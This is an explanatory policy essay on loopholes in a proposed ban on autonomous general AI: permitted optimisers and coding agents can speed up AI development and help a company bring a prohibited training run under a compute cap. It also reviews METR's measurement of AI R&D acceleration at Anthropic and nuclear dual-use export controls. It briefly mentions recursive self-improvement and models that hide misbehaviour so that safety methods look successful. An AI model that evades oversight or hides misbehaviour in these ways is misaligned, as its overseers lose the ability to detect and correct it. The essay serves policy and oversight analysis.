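# How a Ban on Autonomous General AI Should Treat the Permitted Tools That Help Build It

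## What the three-property rule bans and what it leaves open

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how independently they act, how many kinds of task they can do, and how well they do them. Some proposals for regulation would ban only systems that rank high on all three, and would allow the rest under lighter rules. Anthony Aguirre argues for such a rule in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which also covers what companies should build instead of the banned systems. Aguirre is a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies.

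The three-property rule bans AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. Systems that lack at least one of these properties are allowed, and are called permitted tools. Some permitted tools are useful for AI development, which is the research and engineering, done by people or AI systems, that makes AI systems more capable. A company can therefore use permitted tools to build a banned system, and a legislature that adopts the rule has to decide what, if anything, to do about that.

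### Three properties and one closed gate

Aguirre reads AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence, which he also calls capability, is competence at cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give a test for each. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Financial trading bots meet this test, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does not. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, is competent at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has strong generality, but AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does not. A system has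 strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best, as AlphaFold does, or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks, which GPT-4 does not.

Aguirre uses the term Tool AI for systems that do not combine all three properties, and describes such a system as "a controllable tool for human use". He sorts systems into risk tiers by how many of the properties they are strong in, and the requirements increase with that number. Most of these requirements depend on a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risk stays below an agreed level.

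| Strong in | Aguirre's example | What he would require |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | Auction-bidding bot | Nothing before training; possibly a safety case before deployment, "based on risk and use" |
| Generality only | Small language model | Same |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | Same |
| Autonomy and generality | Limited personal assistant | Registration before training; approved safety case and independent audits before deployment |
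| Autonomy and intelligence | Self-driving car | Same |
| Generality and intelligence | Passive "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action | Same |
| All three | Full AGI, which did not exist when he wrote | Approval of a safety plan before training; guaranteed limits on risk before deployment; prohibition above a computing cap |

The last row shows that the tiers alone do not ban a system that is strong in all three properties, but require its developer to get a government's approval first. A system is banned outright if its training takes more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications) or if it runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Below those caps, Aguirre relies heavily on liability. In *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of Keep the Future Human, he proposes making developers of systems that combine all three properties liable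 for any harm regardless of fault, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases. He hopes that companies will then "simply not develop full AGI" until they can control it. A plain three-property rule, which bans the combination at any size, is stricter and simpler but has the same gap.

The table's rows are also less distinct than they appear. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. His March 2025 glossary lists "advanced coding assistants" and "AI-powered research tools" as Tool AI. Scientific American reports that by November, the evaluation group METR had measured an OpenAI coding model that could sustain tasks of about two hours and 42 minutes, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4. Some of today's coding agents may well have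 left the permitted category. A narrow optimiser, which does one job when an engineer starts it, is still in that category, so it is a clearer test of the rule.

### Why a lawful optimiser is a problem

Under a three-property rule, a regulator classifies a system by what it is and can do, regardless of what people build with it. A program that lays out circuits on a chip is in the same tier as AlphaGo, whether engineers use it to design phone chips or processors for training a prohibited model. Such a program is dual-use, meaning it has both ordinary uses and a use the law is meant to prevent.

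A hypothetical company wants to build a system strong in all three properties, and training it with current methods would take 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This illustrative figure is four times Aguirre's cap, so the project would plainly be illegal under his scheme.

The company starts by training an optimiser that takes a chip layout or a piece of training code and searches for a faster version. The optimiser is better at this than human engineers but can do nothing else. Of the three properties, it is strong only in intelligence, so its developer doesn't have to submit anything to the regulator before training it, but may have to submit a safety case before deploying it.

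Engineers then apply the results, and the effect on the cap depends on what kind of saving they get. A better chip, or code that keeps existing chips busier, reduces the money, time and hardware needed for a run but leaves the number of operations unchanged. The run still breaks the cap, but it is easier to afford and, because it needs fewer machines, harder to notice. A better training algorithm is harder for the regulator to deal with because it reduces the number of operations. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the company's system, the run would shrink from 4 × 10^27 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^27 after one year and 0.64 × 10^27 after two, falling below the cap after about a year and a half. If optimisers doubled the pace, it would fall below the cap after about nine months.

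The company can use what it has saved to run more experiments, some of which will produce further savings. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes a passage about Anthropic's Claude models that calls such gains "compute multipliers" and describes them as stacking, with each new one improving the effect of those before it.

Finally the company trains the system it wanted, and this is the first step to which the three-property rule applies. Under Aguirre's tiers, the project's legal position has improved, because the original run would have been prohibited, while a run below the cap needs approval. Even if the authorities catch the company and shut the system down, the optimiser is still lawful and the next developer can still copy the faster code.

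Parts of this path already exist. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for improving algorithms. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that these include algorithms for training the models it runs on. AlphaEvolve is a less clear-cut case than the imaginary optimiser because it relies on general language models. Measurements vary on how much such tools speed up AI development.

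Leaving the path to a banned system open may be harmless if authorities watch for the final training run, but only while that run needs a great many specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. Aguirre relies on this assumption, and efficiency gains weaken it. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?*, a supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), notes that a single paper in 2017 made it practical to train useful AI models on specialised commercial hardware. It argues that if powerful AI could be trained on ordinary consumer machines, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to be more onerous and would fail sooner. That is a reason to limit research itself, as the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would do.

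### What Aguirre says about tools that build AI

Aguirre describes the feedback loop as an AI improvement cycle that runs at several speeds. Over years, AI's success attracts money for better hardware. Over one or two years, people do research with AI assistance. Over months, AI systems generate training data for other AI systems, and over days or weeks, they write their own supporting software. He thought most of this was under way in 2025. In a note, he compares the cycle to chip-making, where each generation of computers has helped people design the next, and adds that "AI will be far more direct".

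*Keep the Future Human* has no provision, in its chapters, notes or four appendixes, on using an otherwise permitted system to build a prohibited one. The omission is clearest in *Engineering the future*, the chapter on Tool AI, where Aguirre lists the main risks of permitted systems: they could give the wrong people expertise in chemical weapons, impersonate people, displace workers, and manipulate users. He does not list help with building AGI. He also expects companies that can no longer build bigger models to work on improving smaller ones. That is sensible industrial policy, but a developer can also bring a dangerous system under a cap by getting more ability out of the same computation.

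Several provisions do come near the gap, and a regulator might stretch one or two of them to cover it.

The note with the closest wording recommends that governments forbid systems "that can autonomously self-improve". This covers a system that rewrites itself, but not an optimiser that improves another system at an engineer's request.

In another, more promising note, Aguirre allows that some especially risky uses should trigger extra scrutiny. His example is an expert virology system, which "even if narrow and passive" should probably sit in a higher tier. The same reasoning would apply to an expert system for designing AI training runs. Aguirre does not take that step, but a regulator could rely on the phrase "based on risk and use" in the requirements for one-property systems to do so.

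The accounting rules come closest to tracking a tool's contribution. Aguirre counts a computation towards a model's training total if a different result could have changed the model's output. The total therefore includes the computation that went into a permitted tool that wrote the model's training data, and the training of any larger model from which it was distilled. On a literal reading, the computation behind optimised training code counts too, unless a person has significantly altered the code. The problem is that the total does not reflect how much computation a tool saved. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. An optimiser that took the same amount would add one five-millionth of the cap to the total, though it might have halved the number of operations in the training run. Trial models that people train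 and then discard on their own judgment do not count at all, so the total omits much experimental work.

The international agency he proposes could respond to efficiency gains by lowering the cap on computation "to compensate for better algorithms etc." He admits that the amount of computation might one day become largely irrelevant, and that regulators would then need rules based on capability or risk. Lowering the cap deals with the consequences of better tools after they have appeared, provided the agency notices in time. Each reduction also restricts additional harmless models.

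The remaining possibilities are liability and court orders. Aguirre wants all parties responsible for a triple-combination system to share liability for its harms, because AI has "a long and complex value chain". He places this liability on those who create, provide or host the models and exempts end users, but he does not say whether the supplier of an optimiser would count as responsible. He would also let judges halt training or operation that amounts to a public danger. In principle, such an order could stop a company from running a lawful optimiser for an unlawful project, if someone learned of the project and brought the case.

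### Recursive self-improvement, in a strict and a loose sense

Since the essay appeared, Aguirre and his institute have turned to the use of AI to build AI. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports in *Claude sviluppa il suo successore* that Aguirre called AI research aimed at recursive self-improvement probably the worst idea in human history. Brakel (2026) demands limits on the use of recursive self-improvement in a statement for the institute, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*.

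How much such a limit would cover depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement. In the loose sense, the term means any loop in which AI helps build a more capable AI, which then helps build the next. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, described it to the Harvard Gazette, in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), as asking an AI to create a better AI, its child, and then asking the child to do the same. In the strict sense, people take no part in the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and adds that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same distinction in October 2025 when he wrote that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI", according to Scientific American.

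The narrow optimiser improves parts of the next AI. Like the three-property rule, a ban on recursive self-improvement in the strict sense would allow it. A ban in the loose sense would prohibit it, along with a lot of ordinary programming.

### Five possible answers

Lawmakers could leave permitted tools alone and police only the banned system, trusting that they can detect and stop the final training run. They could require a licence for certain tools by putting them on a published control list, which usually sets technical thresholds. They could make AI development a restricted use, meaning that people may use otherwise lawful systems for it only under certain conditions, or not at all. They could require toolmakers to build tools that refuse certain jobs. Or they could impose a fixed waiting period after training, during which a developer may not use the new model to make AI more capable.

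Existing law offers two models for restricting how an item is used. Under a purpose test, the same item is lawful or unlawful depending on what it is for. An end-use control requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item is not on a control list. A restriction for AI could resemble a proposal that Willison (2026) quoted in June, in which the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI (the most advanced systems), but everyone else could.

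Any rule based on how a tool is used will also have to deal with capability research and safety research, which share the same tools. Capability research aims to make AI systems more able, and safety research aims to make them safer or better understood. For example, an optimiser that halves the cost of a training run does so for both kinds of research.

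## AI tools that already speed up the building of AI

Google DeepMind has published results for two tools that do part of the work of building AI. AlphaEvolve rewrites computer programs, and AlphaChip lays out chips. General coding agents do far more of that work. An outside estimate of their effect at Anthropic came out in November 2026, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before publication.

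### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches for better versions of a program. An engineer supplies a working version, marks the part that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and scores it. AlphaEvolve sends earlier candidates and their scores to Google's Gemini language models, which return an edit. It runs the edited program through the evaluator, stores the result in a database, and uses good candidates as examples in later prompts. The loop can repeat for days without anyone reading the intermediate candidates.

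Google DeepMind's white paper of May 2025 describes four uses of this search on Google's own computing.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | How it scored a candidate | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | A simulator replayed past workloads and measured stranded capacity | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
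| How a kernel (a small routine for heavy arithmetic) splits up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | Running time on the actual chips | Kernel 23% faster on average, Gemini's training time down 1% |
| Low-level code for FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use | Running time, with a check that the output stayed the same | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip | Chip area and power, with a check that the circuit still worked | Fewer bits in the circuit, with no figure for the saving |

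The data-centre result helps AI development in general the most, because it gives Google extra capacity without extra machines. The circuit is the weakest of the four results, because DeepMind acknowledges that Google's ordinary design software found the same improvement later in the process. DeepMind says the kernel work also saved labour, since the search took days where experts would have needed weeks. All these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't rerun the tests on Google's data centres. But running time is easy to measure, so there is little reason to dispute whether one kernel is faster than another.

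The method works only where a computer can grade the answer. An engineer can write an evaluator for a kernel's speed, but not for whether a research question is worth asking.

### AlphaChip and its critics

AlphaChip places a chip's macros, large components such as memory blocks, one at a time on a grid. Conventional software then fits the much smaller logic cells around them. Only the finished layout gets a score, which penalises long wires, congested wiring and overcrowded areas. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, repeating the process many times and learning to favour the choices that led to better scores. Google trains it on earlier chip blocks before using it on a new one.

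Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their chip-layout method, later named AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who needed months. Google reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in the human layouts, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium TPU, with wires 6.2% shorter. Shorter wires can make a chip faster or reduce its power use, but Google gave no figure for how much sooner a training run finishes.

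Independent researchers have had trouble confirming the advantage. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 from Google's partly released code. They found that a commercial layout tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better than it. They also found that Google's code started from positions that a commercial tool had worked out, and that results got worse without them. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked for the design-software vendor Synopsys, argued that the *Nature* paper left out too much for anyone to reproduce it.

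Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in November 2024 that the San Diego team had not run their method properly. The team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used half the graphics processors and about a twentieth of the machines that gather practice runs, stopped before the system had finished learning, and tested on older chip technology. These are serious faults in a replication, but Google is partly to blame for the missing training, because its training blocks are proprietary and it did not release a pre-trained version until 2024. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand with an addendum.

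Google's use of the layouts in products shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but not that a commercial tool would have done worse on the same blocks, which is the main point in dispute. AlphaChip is a permitted tool under the three-property rule whichever side is right, because it is strong in at most one of the properties, intelligence.

### Is AlphaEvolve narrow?

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because a general language model writes every edit. When DeepMind's researchers restricted the system to a smaller model, it found worse solutions.

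The system as a whole is also fairly general. Engineers have applied it to job scheduling, chip circuits and open problems in mathematics without retraining it for each. This range puts it closer to GPT-4 than to AlphaFold on Aguirre's test for generality. It is also strong in intelligence, because it matches experts at its best tasks.

Aguirre's test is harder to apply to the remaining property, autonomy. He counts a trading bot as strongly autonomous, and AlphaEvolve also takes many steps without supervision. But an engineer chooses the problem, writes the evaluator and decides whether to use the result. It seems more natural to call AlphaEvolve a general and capable tool under human control, which would make it a permitted tool in the stricter two-property tier. However, a regulator who took the trading bot as a precedent could conclude that AlphaEvolve has all three properties.

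### Coding and research agents

General agents are language models that can run programs, read files and work on a task for some time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. One machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

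Anthropic has published more figures than most companies. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into (accepted for use in) Anthropic's codebase. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses Anthropic's figure that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The multiple was 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

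In September Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Its own models made the ratings, so the trend is probably more informative than the percentages themselves.

Staff give much higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys for their small sample, the framing of their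 questions and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as negative. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In a METR experiment in early 2025, as Kwa recounts, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) goes beyond the surveys by drawing on Anthropic's internal data and around 15 staff interviews. The study took about 11 weeks and ended in late October. METR had done a smaller assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, with ten business days of access and five test tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026).

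METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the finding that the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom contributed by itself.

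The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's reasons for caution: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

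Readers also cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has since announced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability work.

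### Why Anthropic had said "not yet two"

For most of 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not doubled the pace of its work. Kwa quotes the April system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic placed itself "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. In September Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling. That month's system card for Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

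Anthropic and METR appear to conflict largely because they measured different things. Anthropic's test is whether AI alone has doubled the pace of progress, and whether the doubling has lasted. METR's figure of two covers the whole increase, whatever caused it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. The same calculation with the index figure of 1.9 gives 1.72. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled its pace.

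METR also had newer data, from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, the last of them after Anthropic's September statement. Infobae reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR attributed its higher figure to including the three unreleased models.

Anthropic's public wording was firmer than its private view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the company had passed twofold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,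 research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" what was happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

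The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say with much assurance whether Anthropic was above or below two. If a legal duty began at exactly two, whether it applied would depend on choices about method, and in this case the regulated company held most of the data.

### How far a tool can speed up the whole

It may seem odd that staff can feel 12 times as productive in a company that moves only twice as fast. Part of the gap is probably exaggeration, but part of it is arithmetic. Suppose a tool speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the part the tool doesn't touch still takes 1 − *s*, and the rest now takes *s*/*k*. The whole job therefore speeds up by

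1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

The part of a job that a tool doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a tool doubles the speed of 40% of the work, the total time falls to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of the original, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Even if the tool did its 40% instantly, the other 60% would take as long as before, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.67 times.

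| Share of work the tool helps with | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

AlphaEvolve's kernel belongs near the top of this table. If a kernel that runs 23% faster cuts training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, and even an instant one would make training less than 6% faster. Training is itself only part of AI development. However good a narrow tool is, its share of the work soon limits how much it can speed up a project. By the same arithmetic, no tool can double the pace of a project unless it helps with more than half of the work. A general agent can take on more kinds of work, so its share can grow.

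The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, which is too rigid for research. When code takes less effort to write, researchers write more of it and try things they would once have skipped. Kwa allows for this with a more general model in which a parameter, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace other work. At σ = 0 it can't, and Kwa's equation reduces to Amdahl's law. In that case, if coding had taken half of researchers' time, code output could at most have doubled, because there would be no use for more. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so σ = 0 can't be right there unless much of the new code is padding or nearly useless.

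At σ = 1, the usual middle assumption, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. Other plausible values of σ barely change this figure, which is 2.75 at σ = 0.5 and 2.91 at σ = 2. The length of AI-written code has a larger effect. If it is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher is between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model where AI helps less with important code. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, and notes that colleagues at METR disagree and that only Claude had checked the mathematics.

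A company's progress also depends on how many experiments its computers can run. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that estimates the company-wide speed-up by multiplying the gain in labour raised to the power 0.55 by the gain in compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, Kwa's labour gain of 2.5 gives a speed-up of about 1.66, and a gain of 2.83 gives 1.77. Doubling the company's speed would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive. These results are close to the 1.7 to 1.8 that METR's figures imply for AI's own contribution, but the match may be a coincidence, since Kwa used data from the spring and both estimates have wide margins.

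By the same rule of thumb, the 0.7% of computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered would speed up research by about 0.3%. A narrow tool could do much more if it found a better training algorithm. An algorithm that halved the operations in every experiment would have the same effect as doubling the compute, speeding up research by a factor of about 1.37, and the tool might need to find it only once. Google has not reported a gain that large from AlphaEvolve or AlphaChip. Going by the published figures, restricting only narrow optimisers would affect little of the present acceleration, because most of it comes from general agents. Some of those agents may already have too much autonomy to count as permitted tools.

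### Better measurements and a disagreement they may not settle

Several of these estimates depend on guesses that companies could replace with records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes metrics for this. Some would show whether AI could do the work, through tests on research tasks and randomised trials that compare people with AI. Others would show how much of the work AI already does, through staff surveys, records of how researchers divide their time, and counts of the high-stakes decisions in which AI plays a part. Companies would also track researcher headcount, how they distribute their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, and would keep lists of what their AI systems have permission to do.

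Time records would immediately help in calculating the speed-up. Kwa had to assume that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and he writes that data on how time use has changed would narrow down σ.

Two more metrics concern oversight. Companies would recheck AI-written work for errors that reviewers had missed, and would log incidents in which an AI system subverted its instructions or controls. Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best together. A company that lets AI make more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI's work has a problem that would not be visible from either metric alone.

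They also want companies to measure capability work and safety work separately, using the same tests and surveys for both. METR's figure of two covers only capabilities. They argue that safety work may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, and because a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful. If so, a tool equally available to both kinds of work could still widen the gap between them.

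Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share the most sensitive figures only with auditors or selected officials, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals. METR's study resembled sharing with an auditor, since METR saw data on headcount, compute and staff surveys, and the public mostly got its conclusions.

At CSET's workshop, participants with strong views about where the use of AI in AI research is heading tended to fall into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated AI research and very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Some observers see the current use of AI in research as the start of a feedback loop, and others see it as one more programming aid, like the move from machine code to modern languages. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement,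 because each camp starts from different assumptions about how AI research works. A year of faster progress fits the first view, but it also fits the second if the easy tasks came first. Participants still broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it.

METR's result has had a mixed reception. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which suggests that the result can surprise specialists. Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

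## Nuclear export controls on dual-use equipment

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear trade for half a century. A factory can use a precision milling machine to make parts for water pumps or for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors and bombs. Like a narrow optimiser, the milling machine is lawful and useful, but it can help someone build something the law forbids.

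The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agree on common rules for nuclear-related exports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, publishes these rules as INFCIRC/254. Part 1 covers items made for nuclear use, and Part 2 covers dual-use goods. The latest edition of both parts is dated 21 April 2026, according to slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026).

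The rules are not legally binding. Members adopt them by consensus and write them into national law. The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025), for example, marks entries from Part 1 with a T and those from Part 2 with an N. Each government decides its own licence applications.

### Made for nuclear use, or merely useful for it

Part 1 takes its central phrase from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. The treaty bars its members from supplying non-nuclear-weapon states with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing bomb-usable material, unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting used to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The treaty never defined the phrase, so 15 states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a meaning (United Nations, 2000).

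In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the following year. Their meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published its first guidelines in 1978.

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) gives the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own account of how its two lists differ. The list in Part 1 is called the Trigger List because selling an item on it triggers a demand for safeguards. It covers items that their makers designed or prepared for nuclear work, such as reactor vessels. A milling machine does not meet that test, so it can only go on the Dual-Use List in Part 2, even if its owner makes nothing but reactor parts.

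| | Trigger List (Part 1) | Dual-Use List (Part 2) |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs on it | Items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use | Items with other uses that could contribute greatly to a bomb or to nuclear work outside safeguards |
| How it describes items | By illustration, with notes on interpretation | In exact technical terms |
| What the seller's government should obtain | A formal promise from the buyer's government that rules out nuclear explosives | A statement from the end user about the use and its location, and a promise that rules out explosives and unsafeguarded nuclear work |
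| Safeguards on all of a non-nuclear-weapon country's nuclear activities | Normally a condition of sale | One factor in the decision |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has relaxed its safeguards condition once for a large buyer. In 2008 it agreed to let members sell to India's safeguarded civilian sites, although India had not joined the NPT and its 1974 nuclear test had prompted the group's creation.

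Entries on the Dual-Use List must be "significant" and "controllable". VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing by a Vienna disarmament research centre, explains that the group's technical experts discuss removing items that have become too widely available to control. An item can therefore be removed even though it is still just as useful to a weapons programme.

### What Iraq bought before 1991

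The group added Part 2 in 1992. By its own account, it did so partly because a member of the NPT had bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build items that they did. The country was Iraq, though the account does not name it.

Iraq had accepted safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found a large secret enrichment programme elsewhere. Iraqi buyers had equipped it from ordinary industrial suppliers, many of them in West Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Their purchases included computer-controlled machine tools, vacuum equipment, maraging steel (a very strong alloy suitable for centrifuge rotors) and flow-forming machines, which use rollers to press metal into thin tubes. Selling Iraq a finished centrifuge would have broken the 1978 guidelines, but they did not cover machines for forming centrifuge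 rotors. Western governments restricted exports of many machine tools during the Cold War, but mainly to the Soviet bloc.

In 1987 an Iraqi-controlled company took over one of Iraq's suppliers, Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, England. Britain licensed the firm's exports to Iraq on the understanding that they were for general engineering, and later prosecuted three of its executives for misleading officials about the machines' likely military use. The trial collapsed in 1992 after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, conceded that the government had known about that use. The case suggests that declaring a use gives no protection if the officials who receive the declaration prefer not to question it. It is poor evidence about the nuclear programme, because most of the machines were probably for making conventional munitions.

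VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts the first Dual-Use List at about 65 items. Today's list includes machine tools, flow-forming machines, maraging steel, and vacuum pumps and valves, all of which Iraq had sought. Iraq had acquired permitted tools to make prohibited items itself, and the three-property rule leaves the same gap open.

### One milling machine

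Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a computer-controlled milling machine to a pump maker abroad. It first has to find out whether the machine is on the list. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) reproduces the 2019 edition, in which a milling machine that can follow a contour along two or more axes needs a licence if it meets any of these tests:

- Its positioning accuracy is better than 6 micrometres along any straight axis. A human hair is roughly 70 micrometres thick.
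- It has two or more rotating axes that can follow a contour.
- It can coordinate five or more axes at once.

An earlier edition of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list sets the accuracy threshold for grinding machines at 4 micrometres. The group has published two editions since then, in 2022 and 2026, so an exporter today would need to check the entry again.

The pump maker's machine has three straight axes and no rotating ones, so only its accuracy matters. The manufacturer can test every machine it sells, or it can measure five machines and use their average on each axis for the whole model. The machine and the measuring instruments must stay at the same temperature for the 12 hours before the test, and the instruments must be at least four times as accurate as the machine. If the five machines measure 5.4, 5.8, 5.9, 6.1 and 6.3 micrometres on one axis, the average is 5.9. The model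 then needs a licence, although two of the five machines would not have needed one if tested individually.

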